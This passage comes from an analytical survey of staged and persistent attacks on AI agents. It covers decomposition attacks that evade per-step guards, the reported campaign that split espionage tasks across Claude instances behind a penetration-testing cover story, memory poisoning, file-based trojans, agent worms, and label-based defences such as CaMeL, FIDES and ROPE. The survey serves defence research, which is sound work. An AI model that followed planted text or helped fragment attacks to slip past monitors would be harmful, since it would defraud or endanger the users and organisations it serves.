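Anyone who looked only at that payment would find a real order, the right amount and the right payee, just as with the two proper refunds before it. The agent's own checks failed for the same reason, since none of the three details it looked up showed whether the earlier refund had arrived.

The second condition excludes attacks that only split one instruction into pieces. Suppose a fraudster splits an order to issue a refund into three fragments and hides them in three files, and the agent puts them together and obeys. The agent makes only one mistake, which is to take orders from a stranger, so a model trained to ignore such orders would be safe from this attack. If fragments counted as stages, anyone could turn a one-step attack into a ten-step one by splitting the instruction into ten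 pieces. The earlier refund case meets the condition because the agent accepts a false claim as fact, takes it as a reason to put something right and then pays, and each of these steps depends on the one before.

Liu and colleagues ran their attacks on Codex and on Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, across eight kinds of work. Of the 479 attacks they kept, 62 had two steps, 237 had three and 180 had four or more. In 387 of the 479, the agent fully completed the user's original deliverable. The researchers kept only attacks that had worked and often allowed more than one attempt, so the collection shows that such attacks are possible in many kinds of task but not how often they would succeed.

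Whether a stage "materially" advances the goal is a matter of judgement. Zhu, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Stealth Apart, Harm Together*, use a stricter test. Their attacker alters two or more of the skills that an agent loads. Let h be the harm on a scale from 0 to 1. The attack qualifies if

h(all alterations in place) > τ, and h(alteration i undone) ≤ ε for every i,

where ε is far below τ. In other words, undoing any one of the alterations must remove the harm. Each altered skill must also pass a security scan by itself.

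One example is a set of three skills that review prescriptions for a doctor. The first plays down drugs that the patient has recently stopped taking, the second lowers the severity of any interaction with those drugs, and the third leaves low-priority alerts out of the summary. As a result, the doctor never sees a warning about a dangerous interaction. Each change has a plausible excuse, since a drug the patient has stopped taking may seem minor and a summary is supposed to leave out minor matters.

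Zhu and colleagues collected 213 such cases, which succeeded 89.4% of the time on average across eight models and three agent programs. To test whether the harm came from the combination, they took attacks with three altered skills and restored one skill to its original form. The success rate fell to between 13% and 18%, and restoring two brought it below 10%. Some attacks still worked without all three alterations, which the definition doesn't allow, but most needed all three.

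### When the last step looks harmful by itself

Supporters of the single-step view can reply that many of these sequences end with an action that looks dangerous whatever came before it. This is true by design in STAC, where only the last call is supposed to be harmful. A careful agent would ask before deleting every archive on a disk, and asking would be enough to save the patent application.

Li and colleagues' own results provide evidence for this objection. On 390 of their cases, the full attack succeeded 95.1% of the time. When they dropped the history and had the attacker ask for the harmful result in a single message, the attack succeeded 72.8% of the time. The history added 22 percentage points, but most of the attacks worked without it. The agent refused only 0.5% of the time in either condition. A model that had learned to question such requests might have stopped many of these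 attacks at the last step, without knowing about the earlier ones.

Some of the steps presented as harmless are also harmful on their own. In Jiang and colleagues' example of tool chaining, a user has an agent create a holiday plan, add an appendix and email the document to a friend. The user describes the appendix as instructions for building a barbecue, but the text is about making a bomb. Any check of the text would catch this when the appendix is added.

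The objection is weaker when the last step of a chain doesn't look suspicious. *MOSAIC-Bench* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) studies an attacker who writes tickets, the short work orders that tell a coding agent what to build. In one case, the first ticket adds a free-form field to user profiles, the second lets users edit it, and the third fixes a bug that stops the edits from being saved. That fix is a single line that the database library's manual recommends. After it, any logged-in user can store any data they choose in the field, and could gain extra rights if another part of the program ever relies on that data.

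Steinberg and Gal gave 199 chains of three tickets to nine coding agents, then ran a program against each finished application to check whether the weakness was real. Depending on the agent, 53% to 86% of the chains produced a real weakness, and there were only two refusals. When the researchers asked four of the agents directly for the same weaknesses, they got vulnerable code at most 20.4% of the time. They had selected the chains for looking like routine work, so the rates don't apply to tickets in general. A strict reviewer might also have objected to the second ticket in the example, because saving whatever a user sends without filtering it is a known bad practice. But the last step doesn't look suspicious, so an agent that only watches for an alarming request would miss the attack.

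Agents also mostly failed to recognize the attack when they could see the whole sequence. By default, each ticket went to a fresh session with no memory of the conversations about the others. When Steinberg and Gal kept all three in one conversation, the success rate fell by 22.6 percentage points for GPT-5.3 but by only 2.0 for GPT-5.4. They say that memory closes about half the gap between staged and direct requests, but by their numbers it closes between about 4% and 35% for the four agents with both figures.

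Other final steps, like the third refund, look harmful only in light of what came before. *Trust No Tool* (2026), which studies tools that behave normally until a particular final call, says the decisive question is whether that call is safe "given everything the trajectory has revealed so far". Bazinska and colleagues could accept this question as a description of a single step, because they also let each decision depend on the full prompt. Liu and colleagues explicitly combine the two approaches by judging each pending action just before it takes effect, using the record of the whole run. A supporter of the single-step view who allows this much history disagrees with the sequence view only about where to place the check.

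The history doesn't necessarily provide an earlier warning. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) marks three points in a run:

E ≤ O ≤ O_exec

E is the point where the agent first commits to anything harmful, O is the point where it commits to the attacker's actual goal, and O_exec is the tool call that accomplishes that goal. The harm window runs from E to O_exec. In the ZIP example, the agent does nothing harmful until it agrees to delete the archives, so the window is almost as short as possible. Someone watching the whole sequence would have better grounds for stopping the deletion than someone checking single steps, but hardly any more time. The window is longer when the agent does smaller harmful things on the way to the attacker's goal, such as collecting passwords it has no reason to have. A check on single steps then also has a chance of catching the attack early.

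### Sequences that no single run contains

A check that uses the history needs access to all the requests in the attack. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* defines a decomposition attack as one in which the user splits a harmful aim h into requests q₁, …, qₖ that accomplish h together but not individually. The definition doesn't require the requests to go to the same session. An attacker can spread them over several sessions, accounts or even models from different companies, and then no agent's prompt contains the whole attack. Testing each decision on its own assumes that the prompt contains all the information the model needs, which is false in this case.

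Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, created 253 harmful tasks for workplace agents, such as stealing data or falsifying audit records, and had a model split each task into pieces, six on average. The pieces can be spread across separate conversations. Three guard models, which classify text as safe or unsafe, judged each piece separately and rated about 97% of them benign. The best commercial agents usually refused the whole tasks but seldom refused the pieces.

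Even at a 97% pass rate, the guard would flag at least one piece in about 17% of six-piece tasks (1 − 0.97⁶) if its verdicts were independent. Some pieces may also pass because the guard can't see what they do. Kothamasu and colleagues allow a piece to refer to a file without saying what is in it. If the file contains the harmful instruction, a check that opened it could find the harm in a single step. The guards were also small models, with at most 12 billion parameters. The benchmark is good evidence that agents and simple filters miss split-up tasks, but it isn't good evidence that every piece is harmless.

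Attackers have used this method on real targets. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation detected in mid-September of that year. A group that Anthropic believes was sponsored by the Chinese state used Claude Code against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. The attackers built a program that divided each attack into small technical tasks, such as scanning for weaknesses, testing passwords and extracting data, and gave them to separate instances of Claude. According to Anthropic, each task looked legitimate in isolation. The program kept track of the attack and combined the results from different sessions, so an instance could do its part without being given the purpose of the whole operation.

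Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work and that people stepped in at perhaps four to six decision points in each campaign. The attackers couldn't rely on Claude completely, because it sometimes exaggerated its findings or reported passwords that didn't work.

Besides splitting the work into small tasks, the attackers claimed to work for legitimate security firms that were testing their clients' defences. Anthropic calls this role-play "the key". The two tricks depended on each other. Testing passwords on a company's network is innocent only if the company has agreed to it, so the small tasks looked innocent only with the cover story. The cover story was also easier to believe when no instance saw the stolen data pile up. Anthropic's account doesn't show how well either trick would have worked alone. Some of the tasks it lists, such as creating a hidden account through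 which the attackers could return, are also hard to describe as innocent-looking.

The cover story worked long enough for the attackers to launch the campaign. Their sustained activity eventually triggered detection. At its peak, it involved thousands of requests, often several per second.

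## The view that an attack is a campaign with stages

Before AI agents, security teams faced intruders who worked for weeks and moved from machine to machine. The teams divided such a campaign into stages and asked at which stage they could stop it. The best-known list of stages is the Cyber Kill Chain, which the defence company Lockheed Martin published in 2011. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Nassi, Schneier and Brodt, 2026) adapted it to systems built on language models. The January version had five stages, and the revision of 10 February (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) has seven.

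Nassi and colleagues argue that "prompt injection" describes only how an attack gets in. Ordinary malware enters a computer, gains privileges, survives a restart, receives commands from its maker, spreads and does damage. Planted text can now do the same to an agent, though it is written in English and runs on a language model. They call this promptware, meaning any input intended to trigger malicious activity by exploiting a language model and the permissions of the application around it.

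Because a model can't reliably tell instructions from data, they conclude that nobody can block prompt injection as a class. In a shorter Lawfare article with the same title, Schneier, Brodt and colleagues (2026) therefore advise defenders to assume that the attacker will get in and to focus on what happens next. Suppose the office assistant treats the false invoice as real. If it can't keep notes, send email or make payments, the mistake does little harm. If it can do all three, the firm can lose money for months and the attack can reach its customers. A test that checks only whether the assistant accepts the invoice would give the same result in both cases.

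### The seven stages

The table describes each stage and shows how one attack moved through them. Nassi and two other researchers demonstrated this attack in August 2025 against Google Assistant, which runs on Google's Gemini model. The last column shows how many of the 36 cases reviewed in the February paper include each stage.

| Stage | What happens | In the calendar attack | Cases |
|---|---|---|---|
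| Initial access | Planted text enters the model's prompt | The attacker sends a calendar invitation with the text in its title | 36 |
| Privilege escalation | The model agrees to something that its training or the application's rules should prevent | The text persuades the assistant that it has a new role | 33 |
| Reconnaissance | The hijacked model finds out which data and tools it can reach | Absent | 1 |
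| Persistence | The text outlasts the moment when the model first reads it | The invitation stays in the calendar, where the assistant may read it again | 17 |
| Command and control | The attacker sends the hijacked agent new orders | Absent | 2 |
| Lateral movement | The attack reaches other applications, agents or people | The assistant opens the video-call application Zoom | 11 |
| Actions on objective | The attacker gets the intended result | Zoom streams video of the user | 36 |

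A language model has no user accounts, so "privilege" here means something the model can do but has learned to refuse. Jailbreaks therefore belong to this stage. The calendar attack also depended on a delay. Some developers limit what an assistant may do while it is handling untrusted content. The planted text got around such limits by having the assistant wait for a later, harmless message from the user before it opened Zoom.

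An October 2024 demonstration against ChatGPT did include command and control. Text on a web page led ChatGPT to save a memory that made it check another page for instructions. The attacker could edit that second page to change ChatGPT's instructions without attacking it again.

An attack doesn't need every stage, even though the stages are called a chain. According to Nassi and colleagues, an attack can skip both reconnaissance and command and control, and only command and control requires persistence. Preventing the agent from saving anything would have stopped the attack on ChatGPT's memory, but the calendar attack could still have worked the first time the assistant read the invitation.

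### The review of 36 cases

The cases date from February 2023 to January 2026. According to the abstract of the February version, at least 21 of them cross four or more stages, but the introduction gives the number as 15. The paper's list includes 22 such cases, with none from 2023, seven from 2024 and 15 from after 2024, so the introduction's figure probably covers only the cases after 2024. No case has more than five stages.

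Nassi and colleagues see a steady increase in how much of the chain attacks cover, with the average number of stages rising from 2.7 in 2023 to 3.8 in 2024 and 4.0 since. Most of that increase came early and depends on a starting point of only three cases in 2023, compared with 12 in 2024 and 21 since. Few agents in 2023 had a memory or connected tools to attack, so the trend may be due more to what agents have become able to do than to what attackers have learned.

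The four-stage threshold is fairly easy to meet because every case has initial access and an objective, and 33 also have privilege escalation, so most need only one more stage. In nine of the 17 cases with persistence, an email or document just stayed where the agent might find it again, which is true of almost any malicious email. If those nine don't count as persistent, 17 cases still have four or more stages, so the finding that many attacks go well beyond the injection still holds.

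### How memory lets an attack outlast a session

When the office assistant pays the fraudster on Thursday, neither its prompt nor the record of that run contains Monday's invoice. This is the strongest reason for a threat model to describe the whole campaign instead of a single step or run.

Nassi and colleagues distinguish stores that the agent searches, such as a mailbox, from memories that the application adds to every prompt, such as ChatGPT's saved memories. Text in a mailbox has an effect only if a request leads the agent to retrieve it. The model reads a saved memory with every prompt, which they describe as guaranteed reactivation, though it may not follow the instructions in that memory.

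An attack through memory succeeds only if the agent writes the planted text down, the text survives in storage, a later request retrieves it and the model acts on it. Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026), in *MemoryDojo*, describe the cycle in two lines:

Mₜ = U(Mₜ₋₁, τₜ)

cₜ = ρ(Mₜ₋₁, xₜ)

After session t, the system updates its memory M with that session's trajectory τ. The update U may copy, summarise, merge or link entries. Before each session, a search ρ picks the entries c that seem relevant to the user's request x and adds them to the prompt.

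Early attacks skipped some of these stages. In AgentPoison (2024), the attacker edits the agent's database directly, so the agent doesn't have to write anything. *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (2025) introduced MINJA, in which the attacker only sends a series of queries as an ordinary user. The agent stores the resulting records itself, and they mislead it when another user asks about a particular term.

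*InjecMEM* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that needs only one message from the attacker. The attacker chooses a topic, such as health, and the answer the agent should give when someone later asks about it. In each of ten trials, the researchers planted one message, added conversations on other topics and then asked about 50 questions on the chosen topic. One target, the memory system MemoryOS, saves every exchange, so the planted message was always stored. MemoryOS retrieved the planted text 46.5% of the time, and when it did, the model gave the attacker's answer 76.6% of the time. Multiplying the two rates gives a success rate of 35.6% for the whole attack.

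The 46.5% is an average of three overlapping measurements: 61.4% for the first question, 42.6% over the first ten and 35.4% over the first 50. If the model kept obeying at the same rate, the attack would therefore succeed about 27% of the time over all 50 questions. The attacker also had a copy of the model, which was small, with seven billion parameters. The text Tian and colleagues tuned for that model failed completely on versions with three and 14 billion parameters, although tuning on two sizes together raised success on the largest to 64.2%.

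*What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (2026) tests attacks in which the agent may decline to save the text. Its 486 cases use an agent modelled on OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent that keeps its memory in files on the user's computer. After the planting session, the researchers delete the conversation, keep the files and start a new conversation with an innocent request. The last three rows below show figures for three models from Daniel Vaughan (2026), writing on a blog about Codex. These figures appear to come from this test.

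| Target | Written | Retrieved, if written | Acted on, if retrieved | Whole attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MemoryOS, InjecMEM | Always | 46.5% | 76.6% | 35.6% |
| MemGPT, InjecMEM | Always | 37.2% | 48.6% | 18.1% |
| GLM-5.1 | 86% | 90% | 54% | 42.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 64% | 55% | 91% | 32.1% |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 78% | 72% | 72% | 40.7% |

GLM-5.1 saved and reloaded most of the planted text but acted on only about half of what it reloaded. GPT-5-mini saved and reloaded much less, but acted on nearly everything that reached its prompt. Daniel Vaughan also reports that planting a false fact succeeded 74% to 82% of the time, and that all three models acted on every false fact they retrieved. The false bank details in the office assistant's notes are one such planted fact.

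The main results in *MemHarmBench* (Wang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) cover what happens after an agent has saved a planted rule. In one of the 288 cases, the rule names a different company as the recipient of a travel reimbursement. The researchers removed the original text, opened a new session and gave the agent a routine task. Rules planted in outside content changed 59.4% to 76.4% of decisions, depending on the agent and model. On average, in 55.7% of runs the agent made the attacker's choice, finished the task and showed no loops, contradictions or other odd behaviour, so a reviewer who checked the record only for such signs would have missed the attack. The rates exclude failures to save the rule, and the researchers made saving easier by having the user ask the agent to adopt a convention.

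How an agent stores planted text determines how hard the attack is to clean up. Yang and colleagues planted text in a single tool result and followed it through 155 sequences of ordinary tasks, using five memory systems. In some cases the original entry survived. In others the agent acted on the entry and recorded that action as a new memory, so deleting the original would no longer have been enough. All five systems were vulnerable to different degrees, and adapting the text to each system raised attack success by about 2% to 31%. The researchers also measured the share of later tasks affected, because a planted preference could redirect one invoice or every invoice from then on.

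Experimenters can easily attribute a leak to memory when something else caused it. In one test in *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026), GPT-5.1 read a malicious document and almost always saved something to the memory it shared with GPT-4o. GPT-4o then leaked data in 50% of runs. But a bug had kept the malicious rule out of that memory. The paper attributes the leak to GPT-4o's search of a collection that included the document, so the test isn't evidence that the attack passed through memory.

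Low success rates can also understate the risk. *Plant, Persist, Trigger* (2026) reports that attacks on memory often worked much less well than attacks within a session on small Qwen3 models, possibly because those models were bad at using memory. If so, more capable models could be more exposed. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (2026) similarly finds that saving and retrieving more helps an agent with long tasks but also gives an attacker more openings. In *Hidden in Memory* (2026), researchers got the commercial assistants ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini to save made-up memories about the user from outside content.

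### Files that become instructions

An attack can persist in an agent without any special memory feature. *Your Agent, Their Asset* (2026) groups OpenClaw's persistent files by whether they cover what the agent knows, how it should behave or what it can do. The last group can include programs that run without the model inspecting them, so a model with better judgement wouldn't necessarily stop malicious code there.

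*From Prompt Injection to Persistent Control* (Tan, Dou and colleagues, 2026) introduces ClawTrojan, a benchmark of 339 such attacks and 23 harmless or borderline controls. In the paper's example, a project note requires release reports to include a short diagnostic block. A later configuration file defines that block as text copied from private notes. When the user asks for the report, the agent puts private text into a shared document. The request is not suspicious, and each file appears to contain an ordinary office rule.

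GPT-5.4 complied at 95.5% of the malicious steps, and at every malicious step in 89.1% of the attacks. It had resisted all the attacks that Tan and colleagues tried from AgentDojo and InjecAgent, two older benchmarks in which an attack doesn't have to persist in files. But they had also used GPT-5.4 to check the ClawTrojan attacks as they built them, and repaired those that didn't produce the expected result. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which they don't mention using for this, is a fairer test. It complied at every malicious step in 74.3% of the attacks, which is still high.

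The benchmark also supports the idea of stopping a campaign at the persistence stage. The researchers' defence, DASGuard, tracks where text came from and removes untrusted text that would act as a future instruction. With DASGuard, only 5.9% of attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded at every step, but the rate went back up to 82.6% when its source labels were removed. DASGuard also disrupted 13% of the harmless cases, and the researchers haven't tested it against an attacker who adapts to it.

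### Spread between agents

An assistant that reads and writes email can spread an attack to other people. Researchers demonstrated this in March 2024 with a worm called Morris II, which arrives as text planted in an email. When the user later drafts a message, the assistant searches old mail for context, finds the planted text and copies it into the draft along with private data. The recipient's mailbox then stores the message, and the cycle can start again.

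One successful injection can therefore compromise many systems. How far it spreads depends on how often assistants retrieve the infected email and how many messages their users send. Schneier and colleagues describe the worm's spread as "sublinear", so it was far slower than the explosive growth people associate with computer worms.

Later demonstrations spread by other routes. Prompt Infection, in October 2024, spread among agents within one system, and AgentHopper, in December 2025, spread between coding agents through shared code repositories. All three worms on Nassi and colleagues' list came from researchers. In four of the 11 cases with lateral movement, the attack used only the permissions of the agent it had hijacked, as when Google Assistant opened Zoom. This can make the harm to one victim much worse, but it doesn't infect anyone else.

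### Demonstrations and real attacks

Almost all of the 36 cases are demonstrations. The four from January 2026 all came from security companies, which found ways to steal data through ChatGPT, Claude Cowork, Microsoft Copilot and Notion AI. In an older case, from November 2024, someone talked an AI agent called Freysa into handing over $47,000 of real money, but this was the goal of a public contest. Nassi and colleagues also mention a theft from the cryptocurrency agent AIXBT as an example of financial harm. According to a news report in their bibliography, a hacker had gained access to the agent's dashboard, which would make the theft a conventional break-in.

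*SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026) lists weaknesses that vendors have confirmed, including EchoLeak, which could extract data from Microsoft 365 Copilot without the user clicking anything. A vendor's confirmation shows that a weakness was real, but not that criminals used it.

The best evidence of real attacks concerns the first stage. Damianakis and Psounis cite a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found over 12,000 injections, or about one in 100,000. Google counted a 32% increase in malicious injections from November 2025 to February 2026. The hidden payment instructions that Zscaler found and the invoice emails of October 2026 are also evidence of first-stage attacks. All this evidence shows that people are trying to attack agents, but not how many agents obeyed or how many attacks got past the first stage.

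There is less evidence about the later stages. In a 2026 report cited by Yang and colleagues, Microsoft's Defender team described "AI recommendation poisoning", the manipulation of assistants' memories for profit. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026) cites recent incidents in which false information misled Meta's customer support agents, but as evidence that agents are easy to deceive, not that anyone had poisoned their memory.

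The espionage operation that Anthropic reported in 2025 was a real campaign with many stages, but it doesn't fit the promptware model well. The attackers were users of Claude who directed it against other organisations. The scanning, password testing and data theft were stages of the attack on those organisations, rather than steps in taking over somebody else's agent. None of the 36 cases was a criminal attack that began with text planted in a victim's agent and went on to persistence, remote control and spread.

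### Describing stages or describing an attacker

A list of stages describes what attackers have done but doesn't show what a particular attacker can do. It covers the attacker's goal but not their access, knowledge, ability to adapt or budget, so a firm can't use it to work out what a fraudster could do with three emails. Morris II and the January 2026 attack on Microsoft Copilot both have five stages, but the Morris II worm needs only an email in the victim's mailbox, while the Copilot attack needs the victim to click a link. InjecMEM and the attack on ChatGPT's memory both achieve persistence, but InjecMEM requires a copy of a suitable model.

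The comparison with malware also makes planted text seem more reliable than it is. A compiled program usually does the same thing every time it runs on the same kind of machine, but InjecMEM's planted text worked about a third of the time on one model and never on a larger version of it. *Prompt Injection Was Never the Real Problem*, by the security company Kodem, welcomes the move away from treating injection as a novelty bug, but argues that the paper relies too heavily on the malware analogy and says too little about the controls that would prevent harm.

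Nassi and colleagues answer that the kill chain is a tool for structured thinking. Their February version uses it to sort 21 kinds of defence. They find many for initial access and privilege escalation, three each for command and control and for lateral movement, and none for reconnaissance. A defender who thought only about prompt injection might not notice those gaps. The number of defences doesn't show how much a gap matters, though, and reconnaissance appeared in only one of the 36 cases.

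The stages are most useful alongside a description of the attacker. For the false invoice, they raise questions that the fraudster's goal alone would not, such as whether the false details might stay in the notes after the first payment, or whether the assistant might send them to a colleague whose own assistant saves them. If either happens, stopping one transfer would leave the firm exposed to the next.

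## The view that the path from untrusted text to action matters most

Even if the false invoice fools the office assistant every time, the firm keeps its money as long as an account number from a stranger's email can never determine where a payment goes. On this view, a threat model should list the text an attacker could have written, the consequential actions the agent can take, and every route from that text to those actions. A defender who guards those routes doesn't need to predict the attacker's plan or the number of steps.

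The main argument for this approach is that the alternatives have done badly. Nasr and colleagues broke most of the defences they attacked, and even OpenAI doesn't expect training to solve prompt injection fully. The fraudster's invoice can fool a model that reads it, but not an ordinary program that checks only where an account number came from, however well the invoice is written.

### Labels that follow the data

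The method behind such checks, information-flow control, dates from the 1970s. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, adapted it to AI agents at Microsoft. Every piece of data gets a label, T for trusted or U for untrusted. If the agent derives z from x and y, the label of z combines theirs:

ℓ(z) = ℓ(x) ⊔ ℓ(y), where T ⊔ T = T and T ⊔ U = U ⊔ U = U

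A result is labeled trusted only if all its inputs are. A second label lists who may read the data. If Ann and Bob may read one document, and Bob and Carol another, only Bob may read a summary of both.

Before each tool call, a program compares the labels with a policy. One basic policy allows a consequential action only if the decision to take it, and any values that matter, are trusted. Another allows the agent to send data only to people who are permitted to read it.

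| Event | Data | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Monday: the assistant opens the invoice | The false bank details | U, because anyone can email the firm |
| Monday: it saves them in its notes | The note | U, copied from the invoice |
| Thursday: the user orders the payment | The order | T |
| Thursday: the assistant looks up the supplier | The account number | U, copied from the note |
| Thursday: it tries to pay | The order and the account number | T ⊔ U = U, so the program stops the payment or asks the user |

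This works only if the note keeps its label from Monday to Thursday. If the notes file stores only text, the account number looks like the firm's own record. Tan and colleagues saw the same problem with their defence, DASGuard, when most attacks worked again after they removed its source labels.

The simplest version of the method also blocks far too much. A model can draw on anything in its prompt, so once it has read one untrusted text, all its later output counts as untrusted. An assistant that has opened a single invoice, for example, can no longer make payments. When Costa and colleagues added these checks to a plain GPT-4o agent, its completion rate on AgentDojo's banking tasks fell from 98.8% to 37.5%, and on its Slack tasks from 93.3% to 20.0%.

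### CaMeL and FIDES

The two leading designs avoid this by keeping untrusted text away from the model that makes the decisions. They build on an idea that the programmer Simon Willison published in 2023. In it, one model plans and calls tools without reading untrusted text, while a second, quarantined model reads that text but has no tools.

In CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025, the planning model sees only the user's request and writes the whole plan in advance as a Python program. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that an interpreter then runs the program and tags each value with its sources and permitted readers. To pay an invoice, the program might open it, have the quarantined model extract the account number, and pass the number to the payment tool. An instruction hidden in the invoice can't add a step, because the program was written before the invoice was opened.

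But the false invoice doesn't need an extra step, because the program would pay whatever account number the quarantined model extracted. CaMeL stops the payment only if the firm also has a policy that account numbers must come from a trusted source. The tags make such a policy possible. In an example in *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), the quarantined model takes a recipient's address from an email, and the address keeps its untrusted label.

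*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL without any such policies in systems where one agent delegates work to others. Across five models, attacks succeeded an average of 12.9% of the time without CaMeL and 0.2% of the time with CaMeL on every agent. These figures show that a fixed plan stops attackers from adding actions, but they don't show that it stops them from supplying false account numbers. They also show little about how much CaMeL helps the newest models, since even without it the attacks succeeded 0% of the time against GPT-5.5 and 1.5% of the time against Claude Fable 5.

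All the remaining successful attacks had the same cause. The main agent's planner never reads the text returned from a database, but its program can paste that text into a message to another agent. The second agent treats the message as its user's request and follows any instructions in it. In one demonstration, a system that was supposed to send a summary of job applicants to a colleague also emailed it to an outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues fixed this by giving agents separate channels for instructions and data, after which no attack succeeded. As with the assistant's notes, the protection fails wherever data loses its label.

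CaMeL makes agents less useful. On AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks for several agents, it lowered the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average and by 13.4 for the two strongest models. The separate channels lowered these rates by another 3.2 and 0.85 points respectively. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten defences against attacks that adapted to each one. CaMeL was the most effective overall, but it reduced ordinary task completion the most on four of the five models. *ToolFence* (2026) found it significantly slower than simple filters.

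FIDES, the design by Costa and colleagues, plans one step at a time. It replaces each untrusted value with a variable name, which the planner can pass to a tool without reading the contents. If the next step depends on the contents, the planner can have the quarantined model answer a restricted question, such as whether an email contains a meeting request. A policy may accept a yes-or-no answer derived from untrusted text because the answer carries only one bit of information. The planner can also read the contents directly, but then its prompt becomes untrusted and the policy checks restrict what it can do next.

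With policy checks on, AgentDojo's scoring still counted three successful attacks against FIDES, but Costa and colleagues judged that none was real. FIDES with GPT-4o completed 41.0% to 59.0% of tasks, depending on the type of work, while the unprotected agent completed 70.0% to 98.8%. With o1, a better model, FIDES's completion rate on travel tasks rose from 41% to 68%.

Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues (2026), most of them from the same group, argue in *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* that such comparisons are unfair. In practice, an unprotected agent must ask a person before each consequential action, while FIDES must ask only when an action fails the label check. They also built a successor to FIDES, Prudentia, whose planner knows the labels and policies and can plan around them. The table shows their AgentDojo results with GPT-5. The last column gives the total number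 of approvals needed across all the tasks the agent completed.

| Agent | Tasks completed without approvals | Tasks completed with unlimited approvals | Approvals needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| No labels | 35.1% | 72.3% | 52.0 |
| Labels, nothing hidden | 43.4% | 72.3% | 40.4 |
| FIDES | 57.1% | 78.9% | 41.3 |
| Prudentia | 72.7% | 80.0% | 7.3 |

By this measure the protection makes the agent more useful, since the agent does twice as much work without interrupting anyone. But with GPT-4o, Prudentia cost an average of 3.9 to 6.3 cents per task, about four to ten times as much as labels alone.

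Some of the reduction in approvals comes from letting the user endorse a document once instead of approving each action that follows from it. For an email with ten tasks, one approval replaces ten. But the endorsement covers the whole email, so a user who overlooks a planted eleventh task has approved that too. Kolluri and colleagues counted approvals in runs without attacks and assumed that people would reject malicious actions, so their results don't show how often a busy employee would endorse a false invoice.

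### Counting steps and counting links

If the route matters more than the plan, the length of an attack can be misleading. Hossain and Haldar (2026), in *Structurally Close, Temporally Distant*, published in September, measure how far an injection is from a sensitive action in two ways. Sequence distance, D_T, counts the steps between them in the record. Influence distance, D_I, is the length of the shortest chain between them when the chain may also follow recorded dependences. For example, one link joins the moment when an agent saves a note to the moment when it reads the note again. The gap is

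G = D_T − D_I

In one run of 26 events, the agent sent an email 16 steps after it read the injection, but a chain of only five links connected the injection to the email. For the office assistant, Monday's note and Thursday's lookup would be one link apart even if the assistant had filed a hundred other invoices in between.

A chain can also include ordinary links from one event to the next, so influence distance can never be greater than sequence distance, and some links in the shortest chain may not be real dependences. Even a recorded dependence shows only that the earlier text could have influenced the action.

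Hossain and Haldar compared 454 pairs of injections and sensitive actions from 360 runs and found a median gap of nine. Much of this gap comes from a rule that links each tool call to its own result. Without that rule, the median fell to three, though 91.0% of pairs still had a gap. In a separate set of banking tasks, where the injection was typically five steps from the action, the median gap was zero.

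Across 274 pairs from GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o, a larger gap did not predict that an attack would succeed after accounting for sequence distance, model and attack type. The estimated effect was small and could be due to chance (p = 0.088). The sample is too small to rule out an effect, but the gap shouldn't be used as a risk score. Sequence distance did predict success, with each extra step lowering the odds by about 10%.

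The researchers also tried blocking any sensitive action within a set distance of untrusted text. With a limit of two or three links, this caught five more of the 201 attack actions than a limit of the same number of steps, without stopping any more legitimate ones. With a limit of eight, it caught 48 more attack actions but also stopped 15 more of the 73 legitimate ones. Labels don't need a limit, because an account number from untrusted text stays untrusted however many times it is copied. The study is good evidence that untrusted text can be only a few links from an action even when the record is long, but it gives defenders who already use labels little reason to count links.

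### ROPE

A firm can't simply ban every value that isn't in the user's request, because users rarely type out account numbers. Ma, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *ROPE*, published in August, let the acceptable sources depend on the task. ROPE stands for Routed Origin Policy Enforcement, and it recognises three trusted origins:

- the user's request and verified identity
- a source that the user named and the platform has authenticated, such as a verified email sender
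- protected records of the user's own actions, such as completed payments.

Before anyone uses the agent, a model lists the tools that can change something and the inputs through which an attacker could do harm, such as the recipient of a payment. People then review the list. For each task, a model called the router reads only trusted information and decides which origins are acceptable for each of those inputs. As the agent works, a program records where everything it reads came from. It allows a call to tool f at step t only if

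xₚ ∈ Admₜ(πᵣ(f, p)) for every sensitive input p

Here xₚ is the value the agent proposes, πᵣ(f, p) is the rule for that input given the request r, and Admₜ is the set of values the rule accepts at that point. No model takes part in this final check, whereas some defences judge the agent's intent from the record.

When the user asks the assistant to pay a regular supplier, the rule could accept only account numbers that appear in the request or in past payments. The program refuses the fraudster's number because it appears in neither. It accepts the supplier's old number, and the rule doesn't restrict how the assistant looks for it.

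Ma and colleagues tested ROPE on AgentLAB's task-injection cases, about 250 for each model.

| Model | Attack success, undefended | Attack success with ROPE | User's tasks completed under attack with ROPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 71.0% | 0% | 40.9% |
| Qwen3-235B | 69.8% | 0% | 47.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 28.7% | 0% | 45.7% |

Ma and colleagues explain that spreading an attack over several steps changes when the agent reads the planted text, but not where the attacker's values come from. This explanation fits the design. No other defence that reached 0% on a model completed as many tasks. But the test covered only one of AgentLAB's five attack types, and its cases were not tailored to ROPE. In a separate test, adapting the attacks to the defence made almost no difference.

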